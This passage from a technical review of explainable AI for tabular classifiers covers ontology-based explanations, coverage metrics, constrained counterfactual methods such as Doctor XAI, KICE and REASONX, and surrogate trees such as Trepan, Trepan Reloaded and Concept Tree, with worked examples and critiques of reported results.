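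Papi, Cima and colleagues (2024) use such mappings to define an explanation in *Semantic Explanations of Classifiers through the Ontology-Based Data Management Paradigm*. Let $\text{cert}(\eta)$ be all the cases for which a description $\eta$ must be true, given the mapping and the ontology. Then $\eta$ explains the decision of classifier $\gamma$ on case $i$ if

$$i \in \text{cert}(\eta) \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma(j) = \gamma(i) \text{ for every } j \in \text{cert}(\eta)$$

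The description must fit the case, and every other case it fits must get the same decision. An explanation is among the best if no other explanation covers all the same cases and more.

Their example is a classifier that recommends a film if its critic and public ratings average at least 5 out of 10 and it has no famous actors. It recommends a film with two perfect ratings, a low budget and no famous actors. The mapping labels a film with a perfect public rating "publicly acclaimed", one with a perfect critic rating "critically acclaimed", and one with a low budget and no famous actors a B-movie. The ontology classes both kinds of acclaimed film as cult movies. The best explanation for the recommendation is that the film is a cult movie and a B-movie.

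This is true of every film it covers, since one perfect rating already brings the average to 5. But a reader would conclude that a low budget helps, when the classifier never uses the budget. The explanation mentions budget because the vocabulary had no concept for an unknown cast alone. If someone added that concept, "cult movie with an unknown cast" would cover more films and replace the misleading explanation. The definition guarantees that the named concepts are sufficient for the decision, which is a useful form of faithfulness, but not that the model relies on each of them.

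A single counterexample is enough to reject a proposed explanation, but Papi and colleagues prove that checking an explanation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They provide proofs and an algorithm for columns with finitely many values, but report no experiment with users.

*InterpretME* presents a working tool that stores a record of how a model was trained, together with its LIME explanations, in a knowledge graph. The user writes an input file that defines each feature. In the example on *InterpretME*'s software page, the feature "gender" points to the gender property in DBpedia. The tool then fetches the data, checks it against rules such as "patients without an EGFR mutation should not take afatinib", trains the model and runs LIME. It adds the settings, accuracy figures, rule checks and LIME weights to the graph as statements and links each explained case to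 its entry in the original data. For one lung-cancer patient, this raised the number of recorded facts from 6 to 17.

A doctor can therefore ask which patient an explanation describes and whether that patient's record breaks a medical rule. In a study with 19 participants, 18 had trouble telling which LIME explanation belonged to which person. Participants rated the clarity of LIME's explanations at 6.05 out of 10 on average and InterpretME's at 8.10. These scores are self-reported, and practice may have raised the second one, because participants worked through LIME's results before they used the graph. InterpretME stores LIME's weights unchanged, so adding the graph does not make the attributions more or less faithful.

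### Building experts' concepts into the data

Both approaches need an ontology or a graph. Cappuccio and colleagues avoid one, because formalising expert knowledge takes skilled engineers a great deal of work. Their experts instead express concepts by constructing the columns. Before training, they take four steps, which one of the two case studies applies to 71 fishing vessels off north-west France:

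1. Group the raw records into units that experts recognise. Here, these were three-hour stretches of a voyage.
2. Add context, such as the distance to the nearest port.
3. Summarise each unit, for example by its median speed and how much the ship's path turned.
4. Train a model, look at its errors and revise the columns.

The resulting model recognised six kinds of movement, including trawling and anchoring, with 98% accuracy. Its columns correspond to things a mariner would talk about, so they need little mapping. But these steps change the model's training data, so they cannot help explain a model already in use.

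After training, the experts' knowledge is used again to limit the altered cases that the explainer, LORE, works from. LORE fits a small decision tree to these cases and reads rules off it. The limits exclude, for example, a ship whose minimum speed is higher than its median speed. In the vessel study, the average distance between the altered cases and the original fell from 119 with random changes to 2.2 with the experts' limits. For one stretch of trawling, the tree shrank from 153 leaves to 3.

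The explanations were still poor. In the other case study, on COVID-19 in Spanish provinces, one rule predicted level 3 because the level had not been 3 in one earlier week and had not been 4 in another. An epidemiologist would not reason this way. Cappuccio and colleagues blame the rule-finding method, which searches for the shortest way to separate the classes and does not account for how the columns are related. They conclude that realistic altered cases are "a necessary but insufficient condition" for explanations that match human reasoning. Their two studies support the claim that such cases are insufficient, but it is harder to establish from these studies that they are necessary.

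### Calculating coverage

Few mappings reach every column. Coverage is the share that they do reach, and there are two ways to count it. If $N$ is the set of all columns, $M$ the mapped ones and $a_i$ the average absolute attribution of column $i$ over many cases, then

$$C_{\text{columns}} = \frac{|M|}{|N|}, \qquad C_{\text{attribution}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} a_i}{\sum_{i \in N} a_i}$$

Absolute values are necessary because positive and negative attributions would otherwise cancel. In the ten-column loan table, suppose that only RISK_IX has no concept:

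| Column | Concept | Average absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Payment record | 0.08 |
| Income | Finances | 0.06 |
| Savings | Finances | 0.05 |
| Existing debt | Finances | 0.04 |
| Five other mapped columns | Various | 0.07 in total |
| RISK_IX | None | 0.20 |

Nine of the ten columns have a concept, so coverage by columns is 90%. The mapped columns carry 0.30 of the total attribution of 0.50, so coverage by attribution is 60%. Faithfulness depends on the second figure, because the mapped concepts leave out 40% of the model's measured reliance on its columns. Such gaps between the two figures are likely in practice, since a column that combines many others is often both useful to a model and hard to name.

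Some methods exclude unmapped columns, as Trepan Reloaded does when it builds surrogate trees. If an explainer dropped RISK_IX and rescaled the rest to 100%, the share attributed to missed payments would rise from 16% to 27% even though the model had not changed. It is more honest to show the unmapped column under its own name, with its full share.

Both coverage figures depend on earlier choices. If occupation is the only unmapped column in Patel's version of the census data, coverage by columns is 92% for the 12 original columns but 86% for the 106 encoded ones. Problems with the attribution method also affect coverage by attribution. For example, Janzing and colleagues' model uses column 1 and ignores column 2, which is identical. If only column 2 has a concept, coverage by attribution is 0% with independent filling-in and 50% with conditional filling-in. Average coverage can also hide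 individual cases, so an applicant refused almost entirely because of RISK_IX needs to see the coverage for their own explanation.

### How mappings fail

A column linked to the wrong concept still counts as covered, so high coverage does not show that the links are right. Even a careful mapping can go wrong when a column fits several concepts. For example, existing debt could belong under finances or payment record. If the developer puts it under both and adds up the figures in the table, finances get 0.15 and payment record gets 0.12. The total is 0.27, although the four columns add up to only 0.23, because existing debt is counted twice. The mapping therefore needs a rule, such as one main concept per column or fixed shares that add up to 1.

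Even when a column is linked to only one concept, experts may disagree about which one. With debt under finances, finances lead payment record by 0.15 to 0.08, but with debt under payment record, payment record leads by 0.12 to 0.11. A bank could therefore reverse the apparent main reason for its decisions without changing the model. Two experts should map the columns separately, and the developer should recalculate the explanation for each mapping. If the order of the concepts changes, readers need to know that it depends on the hierarchy.

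A concept can also hide a column that acts as a proxy for something else. Postcode belongs under "address", but in a segregated city the model may use postcode much as it would use ethnicity. Checking names won't reveal this, so someone has to test how well each column, and each group of columns under one concept, predicts ethnicity or other protected traits. Explanations should then show any suspicious columns separately.

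Sources also go out of date. SemTab ties its 2025 answers to the 20 July 2024 copy of Wikidata because later edits could change which answer is correct. When American hospitals changed coding systems in October 2015, type 2 diabetes moved from codes beginning with 250 to codes beginning with E11. A mapping that includes only the newer codes will miss the disease in older records, even though its coverage by columns is unchanged. Recording the source's version and checking how many values in each column have a link would catch this.

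## Using domain knowledge to choose the cases an explainer tests

Once the columns are linked to concepts, a taxonomy or knowledge graph can help choose the cases that LIME, a local surrogate tree or a counterfactual search runs through the model. It can make these cases more realistic, for instance by changing related diagnoses together, or more relevant, by changing columns the reader knows. Either way, the explainer tests a different part of the model's behaviour.

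### How Doctor XAI builds its cases

*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) uses ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, to choose the cases it tests. ICD-9 groups specific codes under general ones. For example, 276.1, 276.2 and 276.4 are all under 276, disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. The model being explained, Doctor AI, is a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit. Its input for each patient is a sequence of visits, each a list of codes, rather than a row in a table. Doctor XAI flattens these sequences into a table only at the end, so that a decision tree can use them.

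The method begins by measuring how similar two codes are. If $L$ is the most specific category that contains both codes, $R$ is the top of the hierarchy and $d$ counts the steps between two points, then

$$\text{similarity}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2\,d(L,R)}{d(c_1,L) + d(c_2,L) + 2\,d(L,R)}$$

In a simplified hierarchy of chapters, three-digit categories and full codes, codes 276.1 and 276.2 share the category 276, two steps below the top, so their similarity is 4/(1 + 1 + 4), or 2/3. Code 276.1 and the diabetes code 250.0 share only a chapter, so their similarity is 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or 1/3. Code 276.1 and 530.1, a disease of the oesophagus, share only the top of the hierarchy, so their similarity is 0. Without a hierarchy, a broken hand would be as different from a broken wrist as from food poisoning.

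The distance between two visits is the smallest total weight of edits that turns one list of codes into the other. Replacing a code has a weight of 1 minus the similarity of the two codes, and adding or removing a code has a weight of 1. To compare two patients, the method lines up their visits in order, even if one patient had more visits, and adds up the distances. It then selects the real patients closest to the one whose prediction needs explaining.

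Next, Doctor XAI creates synthetic patients by altering these real neighbours. It does not alter the original patient, because the model might make the same prediction for every copy, and a tree would then have nothing to tell apart. The method picks one code in a neighbour's history at random and removes every code that shares its prefix. Panigutti and colleagues give this example, in which the random pick is 276.4:

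| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 276.1, 276.2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 507, 530 | 276.2, 530.19 |
| After | – | 530.1 | 507, 530 | 530.19 |

The history contains seven different codes, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to keep or remove them individually. Grouping the codes into three categories reduces this to 2³ = 8, and each combination tests whether a general condition matters to the model. The results are not always realistic. For example, this synthetic patient has a hospital visit without a diagnosis. Removing codes also cannot show what the model would predict for a patient with a disease that none of the neighbours has.

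Doctor AI then makes predictions for the synthetic patients, and the method flattens each patient's history into one value per code. A code's value is the sum of 1/2 if it occurs in the last visit, 1/4 if it occurs in the visit before, 1/8 for the one before that, and so on. In the unaltered history above, 276.2 occurs in the first and last of four visits, so its value is 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625. A decision tree learns to imitate Doctor AI's predictions from these values, and the branch that the original patient follows becomes the explanation. In one explanation, the rule required a value above 0.12 for code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, which means that a doctor had recorded the condition in at least one of the last three visits.

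### Whether the ontology made Doctor XAI more faithful

Panigutti and colleagues tested three versions of the method on 1,000 patients from a Boston hospital's intensive-care records. The first used ICD-9 both to choose the neighbours and to remove related codes together. The second used ICD-9 only to choose the neighbours, and the third did not use it. The second and third versions altered each flattened value independently with random noise. The researchers measured fidelity with the F1 score, which rises when a tree finds diagnoses that the model predicts and falls when it adds others. In each table cell, the first figure is for a tree trained on synthetic patients, and the second is for a tree trained directly on the real neighbours.

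| Neighbours chosen by | Altered by | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9 | Removing related codes | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.12 |
| ICD-9 | Independent noise | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.10 |
| Overlap of exact codes | Independent noise | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.68 |

For trees trained on synthetic patients, the full ontology version always scored highest, although its lead with 50 neighbours was only 0.01. Using ICD-9 only to choose the neighbours did not reliably help. This version scored higher than the one without an ontology with 30 neighbours, but lower with 10 and 50.

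Part of the lead probably comes from an easier test, because the researchers measured fidelity on held-out synthetic patients that each version generated in its own way. The first two versions choose the same real neighbours, so their trees trained on those neighbours should be the same. But with 10 neighbours, these trees scored 0.81 when tested on patients with related codes removed and 0.70 on patients altered by noise. The two versions' trees trained on synthetic patients differ by 0.16, so the test cases may account for up to about two thirds of that gap. The researchers also didn't test a version that removed codes at random without the hierarchy, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of ICD-9 from the benefit of removing codes instead of adding noise.

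A second measure, the "hit" score, measures the tree's agreement with the model on the original patient. It was between 0.98 and 1 for all trees trained on synthetic patients. A high score is easy to get because the model outputs only 10 of 272 diagnosis groups. If the score counts all groups equally, a tree that predicted no diagnosis would get 0.96.

There is less evidence on rule complexity. Panigutti and colleagues plotted the number of conditions per rule only for the two versions that use ICD-9, and gave no averages. Rules grew longer as the number of neighbours rose, and with many neighbours their length varied more when the method removed related codes. The plots leave out the version without an ontology, so they don't show whether ICD-9 made the rules shorter. An earlier local method produced short rules without an ontology, as Panigutti (2022) reports in *eXplainable AI for trustworthy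 healthcare applications*. When it explained a random forest trained on yeast data, its rules had 2.9 conditions on average, against 9.1 for a single tree that covered all the cases.

### Excluding cases that break a rule

Few tables come with a hierarchy as detailed as ICD-9, but developers can still write rules about which rows make sense. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that each forbid a combination of values. One rule in its housing example forbids Manhattan properties with more than four bedrooms. Under another, if two properties are of the same type, the one with more bedrooms and more bathrooms cannot have less floor space.

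Their method starts with counterfactuals from DiCE, a widely used tool that looks for several different ways to change a decision. A solver moves each counterfactual to the nearest row that obeys the rules. The method then runs the model again to check that the decision still changes, and keeps searching if it doesn't. On four tables, between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke a rule, while none of the corrected ones did. On most of the tables, the corrected ones scored less than 10% worse on distance from the original case and about 3% worse on variety.

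The search produces zero violations because it enforces the same rules that the test checks. The cases may still look unrealistic to a person. In one example, the model predicts that a Manhattan flat with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet is worth under $1 million. DiCE suggests 1,750 square feet with the same rooms. The rules reject this because the data include a flat with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and only 1,400 square feet. The accepted alternatives include a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and another with four bedrooms and one bathroom. An estate agent would probably find DiCE's suggestion more believable. Software can extract such rules from a table, which saves experts' time, but a rule found this way may reflect only a gap in the data.

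Experts can also supply the limits themselves. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that stores domain knowledge as a logic program that defines the changes a counterfactual may make. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) combines fixed limits with a graph of how columns are related. The expert's graph can be incomplete because the method searches the data for missing relationships. The method penalises counterfactuals that conflict with the graph but doesn't exclude them as a fixed limit would, so one may still be chosen if it is much closer to the original case than the alternatives.

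### Preferring changes that the reader knows

A counterfactual can be realistic and still mean nothing to its reader. Jeyasothy and colleagues therefore apply their general formula to counterfactuals, with a preference for familiar features. Among all cases $e$ for which the model's decision differs from its decision on $x$, they look for the one that minimises

$$\lVert x-e\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \notin E}(x_i-e_i)^2$$

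The first term is the squared distance from the original case. The sum counts changes to features outside $E$ again, with weight $\lambda$, where $E$ is the set of features the reader knows. When $\lambda$ is 0, the search finds the nearest counterfactual. As $\lambda$ grows, the search increasingly avoids changing unfamiliar features. In practice, their method, KICE, generates random cases around $x$, in a growing ellipse that is narrower in the unfamiliar directions, until one gets a different decision.

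The weight can change the answer. For example, suppose a lender refuses an applicant but would approve if savings rose by 3 units or the undocumented score RISK_IX fell by 2. The applicant knows about savings but not RISK_IX.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Cost of changing RISK_IX | Cost of changing savings | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | Lower RISK_IX by 2 |
| 1 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 9 | Lower RISK_IX by 2 |
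| 2 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 9 | Raise savings by 3 |

The answer changes at $\lambda = 1.25$. Both explanations are true, because either change would lead to approval. But an applicant who hears only about savings does not learn that a smaller change in RISK_IX would have been enough. If the explanation calls the savings route "the smallest change needed", it is false. For a model that adds its inputs, the explanation would shift gradually with $\lambda$. If approval required the rise in savings and the fall in RISK_IX to total 4, the answer would be a rise of 2 in savings and a fall of 2 in RISK_IX at $\lambda = 0$, and a rise of 3.2 and a fall of 0.8 at $\lambda = 3$.

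Jeyasothy and colleagues compared this compromise with the nearest counterfactual and with a search that changes only familiar features. They used an artificial dataset, Boston house prices and breast-cancer records. Each cell gives the average squared distance from the original case, followed by the part of that distance due to unfamiliar features.

| Data | $\lambda$ | Nearest counterfactual | Compromise | Familiar features only |
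|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 4 | 0.32 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.08 | 1.48 / 0 |
| Boston house prices | 1 | 1.48 / 0.70 | 1.72 / 0.13 | 2.26 / 0 |
| Breast cancer | 6 | 8.82 / 7.27 | 10.74 / 1.25 | 22.42 / 0 |

On the breast-cancer data, the compromise reduced changes to unfamiliar features by 83% and increased the squared distance by 22%. Allowing changes only to familiar features more than doubled the squared distance. That strict search also found no counterfactual for 20% of the half-moons cases and 11% of the breast-cancer cases, which the averages leave out. Preferring familiar features without requiring them still produces a counterfactual in those cases.

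The experiment provides little evidence about comprehensibility because no people read the explanations. Instead, the researchers trained a shallow decision tree on each dataset and treated the features in that tree as the user's knowledge. They also chose each $\lambda$ to give interesting results. A bank would have to choose its own value. It could show the nearest counterfactual beside the familiar one to avoid hiding the easier route.

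### Querying a tree under constraints

With KICE, someone sets the preference before the search begins. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) instead lets the user add and remove conditions while exploring a decision. It works on a decision tree, which can be the model itself or a surrogate for it, and turns each path through the tree into a set of linear constraints, such as "income is at least 2". The user's background knowledge is also expressed as linear constraints, and a solver finds the cases that satisfy all the constraints at once.

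Their smallest example can be described as a loan decision. A decision tree rejects applicants whose income and savings total less than 5, and this applicant has 2 of each. The user asks what would lead to approval if income stayed the same, and the tool returns the region where savings are at least 3. The nearest case in that region has savings of exactly 3. If the lender later trains a new tree that requires a total of 6, the user can ask for cases that both trees approve, and the answer becomes savings of at least 4. The user can also leave savings unspecified and ask about all applicants with an income of 2.

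This form of knowledge is narrower than an ontology. It can specify that age never decreases, that birthplace stays fixed, or how to convert one currency into another. It doesn't include concepts such as "payment record", although a developer could use a taxonomy to decide which columns to constrain.

REASONX guarantees that its answers satisfy the constraints and the tree, but when the tree is a surrogate, those answers may not hold for the original model. On five credit and income tables, surrogate trees with at most three tests in a row matched the model on 77% to 98% of cases. To check an answer, REASONX can generate 10,000 cases in the region and run the original model on them. It spreads these cases evenly and ignores correlations between columns, so the check can include impossible rows even when the explanation avoids them.

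State and colleagues also compared REASONX with two other tools on 100 people from the Adult census table. Distances were scaled so that each numerical column's full range counts as 1. The nearest contrasting case REASONX found using a three-level surrogate was 0.065 away on average, compared with 0.82 to 1.04 for DiCE. But DiCE found a contrasting case for everyone, and REASONX for 96%. The distances are also not quite comparable, because REASONX measured the distance to a change in the surrogate's decision, and the comparison does not include how often the original model's decision changed too.

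The other tool was Anchors, which searches for a short rule that almost always leads to the same prediction. When the user required 95% confidence, REASONX's rules were right 97.9% of the time and Anchors' rules were right 93.0% of the time. However, REASONX gave a rule for only 70% of people, while Anchors gave one for everyone, so REASONX's higher figure may partly come from skipping hard cases. State and colleagues did not test REASONX with users and name such studies as future work.

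### What the chosen cases leave out

Testing realistic cases protects an explanation against the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited. But there is no sharp line between removing impossible cases and removing informative ones, and a surrogate can look more faithful simply because it has less of the model's behaviour to imitate.

State and colleagues heavily restricted the cases they used to train local surrogates. To generate cases near a person, they held every categorical and ordinal column fixed and varied only the continuous columns, by up to one standard deviation. The table shows the share of fixed columns and the results for 100 people per dataset.

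| Data | Columns held fixed | Fidelity of local trees | People with a contrasting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0 of 10 | 87% | 100% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 3 of 11 | 99% | 96% |
| Adult | 4 of 8 | 95% | 100% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 8 of 14 | 99% | 80% |
| South German Credit | 17 of 20 | 95% | 65% |

On South German Credit, the local trees had a fidelity of 95% but offered no contrasting case for about a third of the people. State and colleagues explain that a narrow set of cases may not include any with a different decision. When it doesn't, a tree that gives the same answer for every case has perfect fidelity. Even where a contrast existed, the tree could not show that any of the 17 fixed columns mattered. Five tables are too few to establish a pattern, but the table with no fixed columns had the lowest fidelity and a contrasting case for everybody.

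Panigutti suggests adding real neighbours until the model's decisions differ, but notes that in sparse data even the closest neighbours may be too far away for the explanation to stay local. Doctor XAI's fidelity also fell from 0.89 to 0.79 as the number of neighbours increased from 10 to 50.

Constraints that help an applicant can also mislead an auditor. Counterfactual searches usually hold sex and race fixed, because telling someone to change them is useless advice. But such a search cannot show whether a different sex would have changed the decision. State and colleagues did the reverse for 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, allowing only protected characteristics to change. In a three-level surrogate of a boosted-tree model, changing sex alone changed the prediction for 6.9% of people, and changing sex and age together did so for 13.2%. Changing race alone had no effect. The figure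 for sex fell to 4.8% with a five-level surrogate, so these are not exact rates for the original model, but they give an auditor a reason to test it directly.

Rare but real inputs are easy to exclude by mistake. For the employment column EMP in the loan table, a developer might allow only the values on the scale, 1 to 3, and exclude 0, "not stated". Suppose the model treats 0 as worse than unemployment and refuses everyone who left the question blank. A surrogate trained on the allowed cases could match the model on all of them and still predict approval for applicants who gave no answer. If 50 of 1,000 applicants left the question blank, the surrogate's fidelity would be 100% on the allowed cases but could be as low as 95% on all applicants, with every error affecting those 50. The developer should therefore exclude only values that cannot occur, and run the model separately on unusual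 values.

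## Building surrogate trees with ontologies and taxonomies

Domain knowledge can also change which columns a surrogate tree tests. Trepan Reloaded favours columns that an ontology links to general concepts, while Concept Tree builds each test from related columns. Both modify Trepan, an algorithm from the 1990s.

### How Trepan builds a tree

An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it grows. If every test splits the remaining cases in half, a table of 303 patients leaves only about 19 per branch after four tests, too few to choose the next test reliably. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik avoided this problem with an algorithm called Trepan, which generates new cases and labels them with the outputs of the neural network being explained.

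To extend a branch, Trepan needs cases that satisfy the tests above it. It generates cases by fixing those conditions, such as "no missed payments", and drawing every other value at random from the usual values of its column. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 real and generated cases to choose each test.

Drawing the columns separately can produce impossible rows, but it can also reveal model behaviour that doesn't show up in real data. For example, the lender that requires clean reports from two credit agencies has only had applicants about whom the agencies agreed. If a fifth of each agency's reports are bad, separate draws will produce applicants about whom they disagree. Once the tree has tested agency A's report, Trepan generates applicants with a clean report from A, and about a fifth of them have a bad report from B. The model rejects these applicants, so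 testing B's report as well makes the tree match the model more closely. More realistic rows, in which the agencies always agree, would not reveal that the model uses B's report.

Trepan Reloaded and Concept Tree compare possible tests by their information gain. For a set of cases $S$, the gain of column $X_i$ is

$$\text{IG}(X_i, S) = H(S) - \sum_j \frac{|S_j|}{|S|}\,H(S_j)$$

where $S_j$ contains the cases with value $j$ in that column. $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when all cases have the same output and 1 when two outputs are equally common. Craven and Shavlik used a variant, the gain ratio, which also takes into account how a test divides the cases.

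For the eight possible applicants in the three-column loan model, a test on any one column has a gain of 0.14. Trepan can then add conditions to form an $m$-of-$n$ test, which an applicant passes by meeting at least $m$ of $n$ conditions. Requiring both good income and good savings raises the gain to 0.29, and also requiring no missed payments raises it to 0.54. This 3-of-3 test reproduces the whole loan model in one node.

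Trepan also chooses where to extend the tree. It gives each node $n$ the score

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node. A node that half the cases reach, with a fidelity of 90%, scores 0.05. A node that only a fifth reach, with a fidelity of 60%, scores 0.08, so Trepan extends that one first. A branch ends when Trepan is sufficiently confident that nearly all cases there get the same output, and the whole tree could have at most 15 tests in the experiments.

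| Data | Fidelity of Trepan's tree | Accuracy: network / Trepan / ordinary tree | Tests: Trepan / ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% / 81.8% / 71.0% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% / 87.6% / 84.4% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% / 91.4% / 90.3% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% / 90.8% / 89.2% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

Trepan's trees were smaller and more accurate than ordinary trees learned directly from the data, though some of Trepan's tests contained several conditions. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by tree size, but a tree of ten tests on obscure codes is still hard to follow.

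### Favouring general concepts

Trepan Reloaded changes how Trepan scores columns. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, start from the hypothesis that people find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones. They measure how specific a column's concept is by its information content:

$$\text{IC}(X_i) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\log |\text{subConcepts}(X_i)|}{\log |\text{sub}(T)|} & \text{if } X_i \text{ is in the ontology} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

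Here $\text{sub}(T)$ is the set of all concepts that appear in the ontology $T$, and $\text{subConcepts}(X_i)$ contains the column's concept and everything below it. The adjusted gain is

$$\text{IG}'(X_i, S) = \begin{cases} (1 - \text{IC}(X_i))\,\text{IG}(X_i, S) & \text{if } 0 < \text{IC}(X_i) < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper illustrates information content with an ontology of 13 concepts. Entity, a very general concept, has 12 concepts at or below it. LoanApplicant has two, itself and the empty concept, which is by definition below every other concept. The gains in this table are made up.

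| Concept | Information content | Weight (1 − IC) | Gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoanApplicant | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.081 |
| Entity | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.097 |

The paper reports 0.04 for Entity, but its formula gives 0.03. With either value, the formula selects the column linked to Entity, although its test is only a third as informative about the model's output. A column linked to LoanApplicant would need about 3.6 times as much gain to be selected instead. The formula changes only which columns the tree tests, so a column called NMP would still appear as NMP unless the developer also used the mapping to translate it.

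The weight depends on how much detail the ontology's makers happened to include. In the 13-concept example, Gender has Male and Female below it, which gives it a weight of 0.54. If the makers had left those two out, Gender's weight would be 0.29, even though the lender and the network would be the same.

In the loan experiment's ontology, gender was more general than being married or self-employed, and Trepan Reloaded tested gender first. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that surrogate trees can help people find discrimination in a model, but gender may be at the top of this tree because of the ontology. An auditor should therefore start from a tree built without one.

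The hypothesis about general concepts is also uncertain. To support it, the paper cites a 1976 study by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, but that study is best known for finding that people name and recognise categories of medium generality, such as "chair", more readily than broader ones like "furniture" or narrower ones like "kitchen chair". By the same reasoning, "income" may be easier to understand than both "monthly net salary" and "entity".

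### The effect on fidelity

Confalonieri and colleagues tested their method on two small tables, one of loan applications and one of heart-disease patients. They wrote an ontology with 28 classes and 65 logical axioms for loans, and one with 29 classes and 66 axioms for heart disease. Each neural network had a single hidden layer, and the networks correctly predicted the outcome for 85.98% of the loan test cases and 94.65% of the heart-disease test cases.

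For each network, the researchers extracted a small, a medium and a large tree with the ontology, and three more without it. The small trees had up to 10 tests and the large ones 21 to 30. The complexity score combines the number of leaves with the number of branches leading to them.

| Data | Method | Fidelity | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Trepan | 92.75% | 2.89 |
| Loans | Trepan Reloaded | 92.64% | 2.63 |
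| Heart disease | Trepan | 89.25% | 3.56 |
| Heart disease | Trepan Reloaded | 88.17% | 3.46 |

The ontology hardly changed the fidelity. The heart-disease percentages are consistent with 83 and 82 matches out of 93, so a single prediction could account for the difference. Accuracy on the true outcomes fell a little more, by 1.6 percentage points for loans and 3.2 for heart disease, although *TREPAN Reloaded* (2019), an earlier version of the work, reports the larger fall for loans rather than heart disease. In a user study, people answered questions about the ontology trees faster and more accurately than questions about the trees built without the ontology.

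These results show that a tree that favours general concepts can imitate a small network about as well as one that doesn't. They come from only one network per table, and larger networks or tables with hundreds of columns might give different results.

### Columns missing from the ontology

The main weakness of Trepan Reloaded is its treatment of columns that have no concept. The first formula gives them an information content of 0, which would normally mean they are as general as possible. But the second formula applies the weight only when the information content is strictly between 0 and 1, so these columns always get an adjusted gain of 0 and the tree leaves them out, however much the network relies on them.

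In the loan experiment, the ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, and Confalonieri and colleagues say that Trepan Reloaded therefore did not consider either column. The network may ignore both columns, as someone reading the tree would conclude, but the tree is no evidence of this because it would omit them even if the network used nothing else.

High fidelity does not rule out this mistake. Suppose a network approves exactly the applicants with a clean credit history, but the ontology has no such concept. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, 930 have either both a clean credit history and a permanent job, or neither. A tree that tests only for a permanent job has a fidelity of 93%, but it gives the wrong reason for every decision. A refused applicant might look for a permanent job when they need to sort out an old debt.

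The problem also affects trees built without ontologies. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods. In two simulations, the method that best matched the forest's use of variables was the worst at matching its predictions. An ontology can also cause a mismatch by excluding a column before the tree is fitted.

Adding the missing concepts works for credit history, but not for a column such as RISK_IX, whose meaning nobody has documented. For such columns, the developer could change the formula to use the lowest weight in the ontology instead of 0. That weight is 0.27 in the 13-concept example, so an undocumented column with a gain of 0.40 would score 0.108, higher than the column linked to Entity, and the tree would show RISK_IX under its own name.

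It also helps to build a plain Trepan tree for the same network and compare the columns the two trees use. If credit history is near the top of the plain tree and absent from the ontology tree, the ontology has probably removed something important. The developer can check by changing an applicant's credit history and running the network again.

### Splitting on groups of columns

*Concept Tree* addresses a different fault, that small trees can leave out correlated columns. It puts every column into exactly one group, which it calls a concept, and each node tests columns from only one group.

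An expert can define the groups, or a program can form them from correlations between columns. In the automatic version, a column joins a group only if its correlation with every member is strong enough, whether positive or negative. A column that fits no group gets its own. This version uses no domain knowledge, so it is a useful comparison for the expert groups.

At each node, the algorithm takes three steps:

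1. For each concept, find a good m-of-n test that uses only that concept's columns.
2. Calculate the information gain of each of these tests.
3. Split the node with the test that has the highest gain.

The rest works as in Trepan. For the loan model, the best test on finances (good income and good savings) has a gain of 0.29 and the test on payment record has a gain of 0.14, so Concept Tree tests finances first and then payment record. It needs two nodes instead of Trepan's one, but each node has a name that an applicant would recognise, and the tree still matches the model on all eight applicants.

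The paper tests the method on FRED-MD, a table of 134 monthly indicators of the US economy covering more than 700 months. A random forest of 200 trees predicted whether the unemployment rate would fall from one month to the next, with 82% accuracy. The expert groups came from the table's documentation, which sorts the indicators into eight categories, such as the labour market, housing and prices. The automatic groups required a correlation of at least 0.9. Each surrogate had at most 10 nodes.

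The table gives fidelity on months that the surrogate had not seen, with the standard deviation over five test runs.

| Largest test allowed | Trepan | Concept Tree, expert groups | Concept Tree, correlation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 74% ± 7 | 65% ± 9 | 71% ± 6 |
| 3-of-3 | 72% ± 6 | 76% ± 4 | 75% ± 5 |
| 5-of-5 | 71% ± 4 | 73% ± 2 | 71% ± 8 |

When nodes could combine several columns, grouping did not lower fidelity, though the results varied too much to show that it helped. All these trees imitated the forest poorly, and even the best one disagreed with it on about a quarter of the months. Its labels are clear, but they describe a model that often behaves differently from the forest.

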